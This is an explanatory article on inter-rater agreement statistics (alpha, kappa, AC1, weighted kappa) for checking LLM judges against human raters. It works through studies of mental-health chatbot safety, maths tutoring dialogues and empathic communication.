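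expected disagreement = 1 − sum of M(M − 1) over all labels / N(N − 1)

Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement as if the first rating were put back before the second is drawn, whereas Krippendorff's alpha leaves it out. With 1,350 ratings this makes little difference, and both coefficients are 0.765, but the gap can be visible in a small pilot. When every item has the same number of raters, alpha exceeds kappa by (1 − kappa) / N, where N is the total number of ratings. For ten items with three raters each and a kappa of 0.4, the gap is 0.02.

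The more important difference concerns missing ratings. Both coefficients allow the panel to change from item to item, because they ignore who gave which rating. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* explains that Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings on every item. Alpha allows the number to vary, weights each item by its number of ratings, and leaves out only items with a single rating. If one clinician had skipped a conversation, Fleiss' kappa would have required discarding the other two clinicians' ten ratings of it, whereas alpha would have used them.

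Cohen's kappa does not suit this design because it depends on how often each of two particular raters used each label, and no two clinicians rated all the conversations. A researcher could calculate it for each pair and average the results, but with an even rotation, any two of the four clinicians would have shared only about 15 conversations.

Pooling label shares across raters makes little difference when the raters use each label at similar rates. In Artstein and Poesio's example of 100 dialogue utterances labelled by two raters, Cohen's kappa is 0.35 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.34. With two raters, Fleiss' kappa is the same as Scott's pi, an older coefficient.

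### One coefficient for five criteria

The figure of 0.77 covers all five criteria together. The preprint also has an alpha for each criterion, and every one of them is lower:

| Criterion | Clinicians with each other (95% interval) | GPT-4o with the consensus label (95% interval) | "High potential for harm" among 270 clinician ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices signs of risk | 0.55 (0.37–0.70) | 0.83 (0.64–0.96) | 4 |
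| Asks about suicidal thoughts | 0.73 (0.63–0.82) | 0.75 (0.62–0.85) | 145 |
| Guides to human help | 0.63 (0.52–0.73) | 0.69 (0.54–0.81) | 134 |
| Is supportive | 0.45 (0.27–0.62) | 0.91 (0.75–1.00) | 2 |
| Respects the limits of AI | 0.74 (0.65–0.82) | 0.56 (0.40–0.70) | 37 |

A combined coefficient can be higher than the coefficient for any single criterion because the criteria differ in which labels are common, and raters' knowledge of these differences raises the combined coefficient.

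Suppose a form has two criteria, and raters label 90% of conversations "safe" on one and 90% "harmful" on the other. Two raters who assign labels at random in these proportions will agree on 82% of the items (0.9² + 0.1²). Within each criterion, the agreement expected by chance is also 82%, so kappa is 0. If a researcher pools the criteria, half of all the labels are "safe" and half are "harmful", so expected agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.64.

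The clinicians read the conversations, and the alpha for each criterion is well above zero. But part of the 0.77 reflects differences between criteria, because more than half of the ratings for asking about suicidal thoughts were "high potential for harm", compared with fewer than 1% for being supportive. The average of the five separate alphas, 0.62, is a better guide to how well the clinicians distinguished good conversations from bad ones on a given criterion.

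Bentley set 0.70 as the minimum for reliable overall agreement. The five criteria combined meet it at 0.77, but only two of them do so separately. None of these values reaches 0.80, the minimum Krippendorff eventually required.

The researchers checked the overall figure in two ways. In one, they left out the last four criteria for any conversation in which a clinician's answer on the first criterion had automatically set the others to "not relevant". In the other, they treated the three remaining labels as an ordered scale. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.81, but neither check removes the effect of pooling the criteria.

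### When one label is rare

The coefficients so far are similar because all four labels in VERA-MH are fairly common overall. On many safety criteria, nearly every conversation passes, and agreement can then look excellent on one coefficient and worthless on another.

Suppose three raters label 100 conversations "safe" or "harmful". All three label 94 of them "safe", and on each of the other six, one rater says "harmful". Observed agreement is (94 + 6 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.96. Of the 300 ratings, 2% are "harmful", so Fleiss' expected agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about −0.02. The raters agree on almost everything, but their agreement is slightly below the level expected by chance.

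Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, traced such results, known as the paradoxes of kappa, to the way kappa estimates chance, and proposed a coefficient called AC1. It uses the same general formula and the same observed agreement, but for K labels it replaces expected agreement with:

expected agreement = sum of p(1 − p) over all labels / (K − 1)

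AC1 is based on the idea that raters guess only on items they find difficult. If almost all ratings carry the same label, raters probably guessed little, so chance can explain little of their agreement. Expected chance agreement therefore falls in AC1 as one label becomes dominant, whereas in kappa it rises. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that expected chance agreement in AC1 can never exceed 0.5.

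In the example, AC1's expected agreement is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392. AC1 is therefore (0.96 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392), or about 0.96. On the VERA-MH data, AC1 would be 0.78, close to the 0.77 from kappa and alpha. Like alpha, the general form of AC1 can be used when different items have different raters or some ratings are missing.

The two coefficients measure different things. Kappa depends on whether the raters found the same harmful conversations. AC1 is closer to the overall rate at which they gave the same label. This becomes clear when the six "harmful" votes fall differently:

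| How the six "harmful" votes fall | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote on each of six conversations | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Two votes on each of three conversations | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Three votes on each of two conversations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every warning in the top row comes from one rater alone, while every warning in the bottom row is shared by at least one other rater. For a safety test, this is the most important difference in the data, but AC1 rises only from 0.96 to 1.00.

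The best argument for AC1 is that kappa becomes unstable when a label is rare. If the raters in the top row had unanimously called one of the 94 safe conversations harmful, kappa would rise from −0.02 to 0.31, while AC1 would stay at 0.96. Reporting only the −0.02 also suggests that the raters can't apply the criterion, when the problem may be that the sample contained hardly any harmful conversations.

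In *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), Silveira and Siqueira calculated ten coefficients for all 1,028,789 possible tables in which two raters apply two labels to between 1 and 68 items. They ranked Holley and Guilford's G first and AC1 a close second, and criticized Cohen's kappa. G is twice the observed agreement minus one, so it ignores how common each label is. Their ranking is persuasive only to someone who already thinks an agreement coefficient should ignore this.

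Vach and Gerke (2023) argue against treating AC1 as a substitute for kappa. One problem is that AC1 can be high even when raters ignore the conversations. If two raters each label 2% of conversations "harmful" at random, they agree 96.08% of the time, and their AC1 is (0.9608 − 0.0392) / 0.9608, or 0.96. Their kappa is 0, as a chance-corrected coefficient should be when the ratings contain no information about the conversations. AC1 cannot distinguish these raters from the careful ones in the top row of the table, and an LLM judge that called everything safe would also get a very high AC1.

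The scales differ too. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in milk teeth, reports both AC1 and kappa because AC1 is generally higher and thresholds for one may not suit the other. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, in which three readers assessed scans of artificial joints, counts 0.80 or more as excellent for either coefficient, which would make the random raters' agreement excellent.

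In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), three people with relevant degrees assessed each set of documents found by search systems. One yes-or-no question was whether a document fully resolved the query by itself, and only 11.8% of the answers were "yes". Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, so on the Landis and Koch scale the same answers show "moderate" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

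From the published figures, expected agreement for kappa is 0.118² + 0.882² = 0.792, so observed agreement must have been about 0.792 + 0.411 × 0.208, or 88%. In the other 12% of comparisons, one clinician answered "yes" and the other "no". A second clinician therefore agreed with a "yes" only about 48% of the time, but with a "no" about 93% of the time.

These two percentages explain why kappa and AC1 differ so much, and they are easier to understand than either. For a safety criterion, the most useful figure is probably the first kind, which is how often another clinician agrees when one calls a conversation harmful. Researchers could report it beside kappa or alpha, along with the number of harmful ratings, because it may be based on little data.

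In VERA-MH, the clinicians gave only two ratings of "high potential for harm" for being unsupportive and four for missing signs of risk. That is too few for any coefficient to show whether clinicians, or an LLM judge, would recognize a chatbot that shamed a suicidal user. More raters wouldn't help much, because the study would need more conversations in which a chatbot shames the user.

### Intervals from resampled conversations

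Bentley gives a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.82 for the clinicians' alpha. The researchers calculated it with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with new conversations. A computer draws 90 conversations at random from the original 90, returning each one before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates alpha for the new set, then repeats this, typically thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting values.

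The computer draws each conversation together with all 15 of its ratings because ratings on the five criteria are not independent. For example, if two clinicians disagree about whether a user showed any sign of risk, the form can turn that one disagreement into five.

The preprint had a narrower interval, 0.73 to 0.80, probably because it treated the 450 items as independent. The items' agreement scores (1, 1/3 or 0) have a standard deviation of 0.292, so if the items were independent, the standard error of observed agreement would be 0.292 / √450, or 0.0137. Multiplying by 1.96 and dividing by 0.722, the denominator of the kappa formula, gives a margin of 0.037 on either side of 0.765, which matches the preprint's interval. The wider interval in the published paper suggests that the 450 items carry about as much information as 200 independent ones.

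The researchers had planned for an interval narrower than 0.10 and estimated that 60 to 100 conversations would be enough. When they resampled whole conversations, the interval was 0.11 wide.

Some software calculates an interval for Fleiss' kappa from a formula that Fleiss published. *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that this formula does not measure the coefficient's precision and is invalid for confidence intervals. A bootstrap avoids the problem, and *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) provides a script.

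The intervals for single criteria are much wider, partly because each criterion has only 90 items instead of 450. That alone makes an interval about √5, or 2.2, times as wide, which would increase the preprint's width of 0.07 to about 0.16. Three of the criteria are close to that, with widths of 0.17 to 0.21, but the intervals for noticing risk and for being supportive are 0.33 and 0.35 wide.

Uneven labels probably account for the rest. If expected agreement is 0.28, each point of observed agreement changes alpha by 1 / 0.72, or 1.4 points. If one label dominates and expected agreement is 0.75, each point changes alpha by 1 / 0.25, or 4 points. A few disputed conversations can then change alpha a lot, and the number of them in a resampled set varies by chance.

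The bootstrap accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of conversations. It may understate even that, because nine conversations share each user profile and the bootstrap draws them separately. It treats the clinicians as fixed. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that in most reliability studies, researchers want to draw conclusions about raters in general as well, but the usual variance estimates ignore the choice of raters. Six different clinicians, especially from another organization, could produce an alpha outside the range of 0.71 to 0.82.

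### The judge against the clinicians

The main judge was GPT-4o, which received the same questions and instructions as the clinicians. The researchers compared its labels with a consensus label, the one given by at least two of the three clinicians, or by the psychologist on the one item where all three differed. Alpha was 0.81 (interval 0.75 to 0.87). For the other judges, it was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.78 for GPT-5.2 and 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are not directly comparable with the clinicians' alpha of 0.77, because a majority vote discards the labels of lone dissenters.

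The researchers therefore added GPT-4o to each panel as a fourth rater. Alpha was 0.76, compared with 0.77 for the clinicians alone. Most of this drop comes from rounding, since the counts in the paper give 0.764 with GPT-4o and 0.765 without it.

Adding the judge to the panel is a weak test, however, because three of the six pairs of raters in a panel of four consist only of clinicians. Suppose the judge had matched individual clinicians in 60% of comparisons. Observed agreement across all six pairs would have been halfway between that and the clinicians' 83% agreement with each other, and alpha would have been about 0.61. The judge's comparisons with clinicians alone would have given only 0.45. The judge has even less influence in larger panels. With five clinicians, for example, it is in only a third of the pairs.

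The comparisons between the judge and individual clinicians are more informative. GPT-4o matched a clinician's label in 1,118 of 1,350 comparisons, and clinicians matched each other's labels in 1,121 of 1,350. On average, GPT-4o agreed with a clinician about as often as another clinician did.

GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians less well than the average suggests on respecting the limits of AI, a criterion that covers some of the most dangerous behaviour. The clinicians' alpha was 0.74, but GPT-4o's alpha with their consensus was only 0.56. Clinicians chose "high potential for harm" in 37 of 270 ratings (14%), and GPT-4o chose it in 3 of 90 (3%). Most of the difference concerned chatbots that diagnosed the user with a mental disorder, which clinicians recorded in 27 of their ratings (10%) and GPT-4o in one (1%).

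The 0.91 for being supportive is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4o differed from the clinicians' consensus only over whether the criterion applied. But hardly any of the chatbots had been seriously unsupportive, and the consensus left out individual clinicians' dissenting views.

Missed harm is usually the most serious error in a safety test. The consensus label was "high potential for harm" on 106 items. Sensitivity, the share of these items that a judge found, ranged across the four judges from 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (82 items) to 85% for GPT-5.2 (90 items). Even the best judge missed 16 items that at least two clinicians considered highly harmful, and Bentley describes the judges' sensitivity as only moderate.

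Among the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha with the consensus but the lowest sensitivity. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but someone choosing a judge for a safety test should still not rely on alpha alone, because alpha for unordered labels treats confusing "best practice" with "suboptimal" as just as serious as missing a danger. A human baseline for sensitivity would also help, such as how often one clinician finds the harm that two others agree on, but the paper does not include one.

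GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians' consensus on 25 items and more lenient on 25, which doesn't support Bentley's suggestion that the judge tends to be more cautious when it departs from the clinicians. Bentley bases this on the most common mismatch, in which GPT-4o chose "high potential for harm" and a clinician chose "best practice" (46 of 232 disagreements). But when only one of the two chose "high potential for harm", it was the clinician in 61 comparisons and GPT-4o in 53.

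Running the judges again would not reveal such errors, because each judge's ratings agreed almost perfectly across five runs, with alphas from 0.92 to 0.98. Different judges also made some of the same mistakes. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an alpha of 0.87 with each other, higher than either had with the clinicians' consensus. Bentley recommends combining several judges to reduce the risk that a model favours its own conversations, but averaging their ratings will not remove an error they all make.

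It is hard to tell whether GPT-4o favoured its own conversations. Its alpha with the consensus was 0.92 when the chatbot was also GPT-4o, 0.78 when it was GPT-5.0 and 0.71 when it was Gemini 3 Pro. But the clinicians also agreed most on GPT-4o's conversations (0.81, compared with 0.72 and 0.73), which suggests that these were easier to rate. In practice rounds, the researchers had noticed that ratings were less consistent for longer replies that covered many points.

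Since the study, Spring Health has expanded the benchmark from 10 user profiles to 100, lengthened the conversations to up to 30 turns and revised the form, which now has up to 35 questions. Belli and colleagues cite the agreement of at least 0.77 between judges and clinicians as a reason to trust the judges, but that figure comes from the earlier version. Bentley says that clinicians from outside the company still need to validate the later versions.

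## Tutoring dialogues: scoring a judge against the majority of three

Many studies report an LLM judge's agreement with the majority vote of a panel alongside the raters' agreement with each other. As with the consensus label in VERA-MH, the two figures are not directly comparable. They were especially far apart in *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI maths tutors. Four judges reached kappas of up to 0.91 with the majority of three raters, but the raters' kappas with each other were only 0.51 and 0.55.

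### What the raters labelled

Five small language models tutored simulated students, played by GPT-5-mini. Each student held a misconception, such as confusing independent events with mutually exclusive ones, and answered a new problem after the lesson. Across 2,250 dialogues, the success rate depended heavily on how the researchers scored that answer. A program that checked for an exact match with the correct answer counted 42.1% as successes, while GPT-5-mini, as an LLM judge, counted 81.3%.

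To see which was closer to human judgement, Lee and colleagues had three raters label 200 of the dialogues. Each rater had at least a bachelor's degree and had studied mathematics at the level of the problems or had equivalent experience. The stated requirements did not include teaching experience. All three rated every dialogue (a crossed design) without seeing the judges' verdicts. They earned $0.20 per dialogue.

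The raters answered four questions about each dialogue, but the researchers compared them with the judges on only one, which asked whether the student's final answer showed correct understanding. Raters could choose "Yes", "Partial" or "No", and the researchers counted only "Yes" as correct. Raters were told to look for understanding of the concept rather than a matching number.

Half of the dialogues were "clean", meaning GPT-5.4 had scored their quality at 3 or higher out of 5, and half were "borderline", with scores from 2.0 to 2.99. GPT-5.4 was also one of the four judges.

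| | Clean: "correct" | Clean: matches majority | Clean: kappa | Borderline: "correct" | Borderline: matches majority | Borderline: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three raters | 88% | – | – | 75% | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 97% | 0.85 | 73% | 90% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 97% | 0.86 | 70% | 91% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 95% | 0.79 | 68% | 93% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88% | 98% | 0.91 | 72% | 95% | 0.87 |
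| Exact match | 52% | 60% | 0.18 | – | – | – |

These labels are good evidence against exact matching, which rejected many answers the raters accepted. They are weaker evidence about which judge is best, because on the clean dialogues the judges differed from the majority in only two to five cases, and each case changes kappa by about 0.05. In one of GPT-5-mini's three mismatches, a student repeated the original mistake of splitting an integral in a way that made it harder. The judge gave credit for using the formula correctly, but the raters decided the misconception remained.

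Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges closely track the human consensus. They do not claim that the judges are better than people, but a reader could easily conclude this from their table, where 0.91 appears near 0.51.

### Why a majority is easier to match

Suppose that every dialogue has a correct label, "understood" or "not understood", and that the two are equally common. Three raters are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one rater's mistake on a dialogue makes another's no more or less likely.

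Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

The majority is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.939

Now add a judge that is also right 85% of the time. It matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061 = 0.807

The judge is exactly as good as each rater, but it agrees with the majority 80.7% of the time, while two raters agree only 74.5% of the time. Because the labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the observed agreement minus one, which gives 0.49 between two raters and 0.61 between the judge and the majority. The judge's advantage comes entirely from the vote, which removed many of the raters' individual mistakes from the reference.

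The same effect appears in real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students and 13 language models label political texts for 14 tasks. When they replaced the individual students with the students' majority vote, the models' alpha rose by 0.08 on average, although the models' labels stayed the same. A majority vote of the models also agreed with individual students better than a single model did, by 0.07.

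Averaged scores produce the same advantage. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, collected three ratings for each of 198 chatbot replies. For how technical a reply was, the judge's scores correlated at 0.57 with the average human score, while pairs of raters correlated at 0.34. For helpfulness, the figures were 0.43 and 0.15. Abeliuk and colleagues say averaging probably explains the difference, because it smooths out individual noise.

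Averaging the three raters' scores explains only part of why the judges correlate better with the average than the raters do with each other. If raters are interchangeable and their scores correlate at r, another rater would correlate with the average of three at r√3 / √(1 + 2r), which gives 0.46 for technicality and 0.23 for helpfulness. The judges did better than that, but the researchers had chosen them for each criterion because they correlated best with these same ratings, which inflates the result.

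The gap does not show that the judge is better than an expert. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a judge with the average of 16 experts and concluded that it agreed with them "more consistently than any single expert aligns with another". An average of 16 is even less noisy than an average of three, so an ordinary seventeenth expert might well have passed the same test.

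### How high a perfect judge could score

A judge that is always right will still disagree with the majority whenever the majority is wrong. In the example, the majority is right 93.9% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with it at that rate, for a kappa of 2 × 0.939 − 1, or 0.88.

The same reasoning can start from the raters' published kappa. If the two labels are equally common and raters make errors independently, two raters who are each right with probability p have a kappa of (2p − 1)². A kappa of 0.51 implies that each rater is right 85.7% of the time and the majority 94.5% of the time. For the borderline dialogues, a kappa of 0.55 implies 87.1% for each rater and 95.4% for the majority.

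| Kappa | Clean | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, reported | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Majority and a judge as accurate as one rater, predicted | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Majority and a perfect judge, predicted | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Majority and the four judges, reported | 0.79–0.91 | 0.74–0.87 |

The majority vote accounts for an increase of about 0.12 in both sets, but all four judges scored higher than that increase would explain. Taken at face value, the model implies that all four were more accurate than a single rater and that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, at 0.91 on the clean dialogues, was slightly more accurate than a perfect judge. With 100 dialogues, that could be luck, but it is also a reason to check the model's assumptions.

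The majority called 88% of the clean dialogues correct, so the labels were not equally common. If students really understood in 90% of the dialogues, two raters who were each right 85% of the time would agree on 74.5% of them, but their kappa would be only 0.26. To reach 0.51, each would have to be right about 93% of the time. Their majority would then be right 98.6% of the time, and a perfect judge could reach a kappa of 0.93 against it. Unequal labels therefore raise the ceiling above Gemini's score, but a judge only as accurate as one rater would gain little, reaching 0.65 instead of 0.63.

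They may also explain why the raters' kappa was lower on the clean dialogues, which should have been easier. If the raters chose "Yes" about as often as their majority did, they agreed on roughly 90% of the clean dialogues and 83% of the borderline ones, but chance agreement was also higher on the clean ones.

Shared errors could have a much larger effect. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* where the human labels are right on 90% of items. A perfect classifier matches them 90% of the time, but so can a classifier that is right on only 80%, if it repeats every human error and adds as many of its own. In the tutoring dialogues, this could happen if the raters and the judge both accepted a fluent explanation from a student who used the right terms without understanding them.

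Raters' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some items are harder for everyone. In the more reliable half of the tasks Nakamura and colleagues studied, the models matched a student's label on about 89% of texts when the other two students agreed, and on 66% when they did not. If raters share errors, their majority is also less accurate than calculated. In the extreme case, if three raters are each right 85% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority is right 85% of the time.

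Judges also share errors with each other. Lee and colleagues reasonably treat the agreement of four judges from three companies as evidence that the result does not depend on one lenient model, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent judges would be. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. At the same correlation, four judges would provide about as much as 2.5. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

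Finally, the raters' kappas may be for different labels than the judges'. Lee and colleagues do not state whether 0.51 and 0.55 cover the combined yes-or-no label, the original three answers, or all four questions. They describe the agreement as typical of "subjective four-dimensional ratings", and one of those dimensions was how natural the dialogue sounded, on which the raters agreed only weakly. If the raters' kappa on the yes-or-no label was 0.75, a judge no better than one rater should reach 0.84 against the majority, about the middle of the reported range.

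### Judge against rater, beside rater against rater

A fair comparison uses the same kind of reference for the judge and for people. Resnick and colleagues call it misleading to compare a classifier's correlation with a majority to the correlation between two people. The simplest alternative, as with the VERA-MH counts, is to compare the judge's average agreement with individual raters to the raters' average agreement with each other. In the worked example, both averages are 74.5%, which correctly shows that the judge and the raters are equally good.

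*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) made this comparison for a judge that checked chatbot replies for specific violations. Six people each labelled 30 replies, giving every reply two human labels. The judge agreed with individual raters 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, and the raters' kappa with each other was within 0.05 of the judge's. GPT-5.4, tested the same way as an alternative judge, reached a kappa of 0.60.

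A judge's kappa with a consensus label can hide a weakness. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge had a kappa of 0.82 with the combined label of five experts on whether submissions were valid. Pairs of experts had kappas from 0.82 to 0.91, and the paper treats the judge as comparable because its kappa falls within that range. But the judge had the advantage of being compared with a consensus label, and its kappa still only equalled that of the pair of experts who agreed least.

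The published figures for *MisconceptDialogue* allow a rough estimate of the fair comparison. If the raters' 0.51 covers the yes-or-no label, two raters agreed on about 90% of the clean dialogues, and the panel split on about 16 of the 100. A judge that always gave the majority label would agree with two of the three raters on each split dialogue, and with the average rater about 95% of the time overall. Gemini differed from the majority twice, so it would agree with the average rater at least 93% of the time.

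On that reading, Gemini agreed with a typical rater more often than another rater did. If the 0.51 covers something else, the difference could disappear. Comparing each judge's labels with each rater's would show whether the difference is real, but not whether Gemini was more accurate.

Scoring against individuals also makes more sense when a criterion has no correct answer. Suppose 60% of qualified people would say a student understood. A judge that answers "Yes" agrees with 60% of them, but matches the majority of three randomly chosen people 64.8% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel almost always. Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the judge's scores against each rater. When a correct answer exists, they recommend obtaining it for at least some items, because a panel of any size can be wrong.

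### Leaving one of three raters out

Another approach is to set one rater aside and compare both that rater and the judge with the others. If there are five raters, the remaining four can often still produce a majority, but if there are three, the remaining two have no majority when they disagree about a yes-or-no label.

Researchers can handle these split items in two ways. The first is to score the judge and the left-out rater against each of the remaining two raters and average the results. On a split item, both then score one half whatever they answer, so only items on which the remaining two agree can show a difference between the judge and the left-out rater. If researchers leave out each rater in turn and average all the results, they get the previous comparison again, between judge-rater agreement and rater-rater agreement. The separate results for each left-out rater still show whether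 the judge does better than all three raters or only the weakest.

Alternatively, they can drop the split items. In the worked example, the remaining two raters agree on 74.5% of the items and are right on 97% of those. The judge and the left-out rater would each match them 82.9% of the time. This is still fair to both, but it removes a quarter of the items, including many of the hardest. Results on agreed items are worth reporting separately. *Beyond correlation* (2024) found that when most items had uncertain labels, machines could appear to agree with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but when people agreed almost perfectly, the machines were clearly behind.

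Comparing each rater with the majority of all three favors the raters over the judge, because each rater's own vote counts toward that majority. In the worked example, a rater differs from the majority only when the other two both vote the other way, which happens 12.75% of the time. The rater therefore matches the majority 87.3% of the time, compared with 80.7% for an equally accurate judge. Even a rater who flipped a coin would match it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge that did the same. On a yes-or-no label, the raters' average match rate is always at least two thirds, because at least two of the three are in the majority on every item.

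The choice of baseline can therefore reverse the apparent result. The judge and the raters are all right equally often, but the judge's 80.7% agreement with the majority looks better than the 74.5% agreement between two raters and worse than the 87.3% agreement between a rater and a majority that includes that rater's own vote.

Leave-one-out results also need careful reading when they count ties. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a language model chose the more persuasive of two arguments. In 84.1% of comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as the left-out rater did. That figure includes ties, so it does not show how often the model did better. Calderon and colleagues also based their formal replacement test on leaving out one rater at a time.

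## Three experts and 21 criteria: judging empathic communication

Raters usually score empathy on a scale of three, five or seven points, so their disagreements vary in size, unlike disagreements on a yes-or-no label. A 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Raters also agree far more on some criteria of empathy than on others. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rate 200 conversations, then compared the experts' agreement on each criterion with that of language models and crowdworkers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

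### Four ways of asking about empathy

In every conversation, a person offers support to someone with a problem. According to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), the problems ranged from awkward social situations to self-harm. The researchers drew 50 conversations from each of four datasets and used the questions that belonged to each:

| Framework | Conversations | Median length | Criteria | Scale |
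|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats between crowdworkers | 75 words | 3 | 1–5 |
| EPITOME | Reddit posts on mental health, each with one reply | 72 words | 3 | 0–2 |
| Perceived Empathy | Accounts of a personal situation, each with one written reply | 226 words | 9 | 1–7 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats with a simulated partner about a problem at work | 385 words | 6 | 1–5 |

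Each expert gave all 1,050 ratings, so the design was crossed. All three co-wrote the paper. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Their shared background may have raised their agreement. But they did not first practise together and settle on detailed coding rules, as communication researchers normally do, so Kumar and colleagues regard the agreement they found as a lower bound on what experts can achieve.

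The main LLM judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its prompt contained several pages of advice on empathic communication, such as acknowledging feelings before suggesting solutions, and three example conversations with expert scores. Most of the crowd ratings used for comparison came from the earlier studies that produced the datasets, so those crowdworkers had no such guide to these experts' standards.

### Giving credit for near misses

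Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. Weighted kappa gives each one a cost that grows with the distance between the two scores. With quadratic weights, the most common choice, the cost is the square of the distance, so scores one step apart cost 1, two steps 4, three steps 9 and four steps 16. The formula, which Warrens (2012) sets out in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, is:

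weighted kappa = 1 − observed cost / expected cost

The observed disagreement is the average disagreement between the two raters over all items. The expected disagreement is what that average would be if each rater gave each score as often as they actually did, but assigned the scores to conversations at random.

Suppose that two raters are each compared with Rater 1 on five conversations:

| Conversation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Cost | Rater 3 | Cost |
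|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Average | | | 0.8 | | 6.4 |

Each rater used each of the five scores once, so all 25 combinations of two scores are equally likely by chance. Eight are one step apart, six are two steps, four are three steps and two are four steps. The expected squared difference is (8 × 1 + 6 × 4 + 4 × 9 + 2 × 16) / 25, or 4.

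Rater 2's weighted kappa with Rater 1 is 1 − 0.8/4, or 0.80. Rater 3's is 1 − 6.4/4, or −0.60. Without weights the order reverses, because Rater 3 matched Rater 1's score three times (kappa 0.50) and Rater 2 matched it only once (kappa 0). The weighted result is more sensible for most purposes, since Rater 3 mistook the worst conversation for the best.

But two raters can have a weighted kappa of 0.80 and almost never give the same score. If a developer reviewed only conversations scored 1, Rater 1 would send conversation 1 for review and Rater 2 would send conversation 2. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, point out that quadratically weighted kappa was originally a summary of agreement but turned out to estimate reliability, meaning how well the ratings distinguish the items from one another.

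Warrens found that quadratically weighted kappa can stay the same when exact agreement rises. In one invented example, two raters give identical scores to 40% of 30 items, and kappa is 0.775. Adding ten items that both raters score 3 raises exact agreement to 55%, but kappa stays at 0.775. This happens whenever one rater's scores are spread symmetrically around the middle of the scale. Warrens recommends linear weights, where the penalty for a disagreement is the distance between the two scores. With linear weights, adding the same ten items raises kappa from 0.545 to 0.593.

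Quadratic weights also tend to produce a higher kappa than linear weights. *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter* (Van Oest, 2023) cites a comparison in which they did so in 19 of 20 published tables. Quadratic kappa tends to rise with the number of points on the scale, so values from EPITOME's three-point scale and Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale are not strictly comparable.

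Like ordinary kappa, weighted kappa can be very low when nearly all items receive the same score. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, ratings on one criterion matched exactly for 78.6% of the items and were never more than a point apart, yet weighted kappa was −0.11.

### The judge, the experts and the crowd

Across the three pairs of experts and 21 criteria, weighted kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The researchers compared the judge and the crowd with the "median expert", the middle of the three experts' scores for each item. The judge's kappas ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, with a median of 0.60.

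The crowd's median was 0.33. This is the figure in the preprint's results section and the median of the 21 values in the paper's table, although the discussion section gives 0.20. Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 criteria, but they still matched the experts better than the judge did on three criteria (fluency, relevance and emotional reactions).

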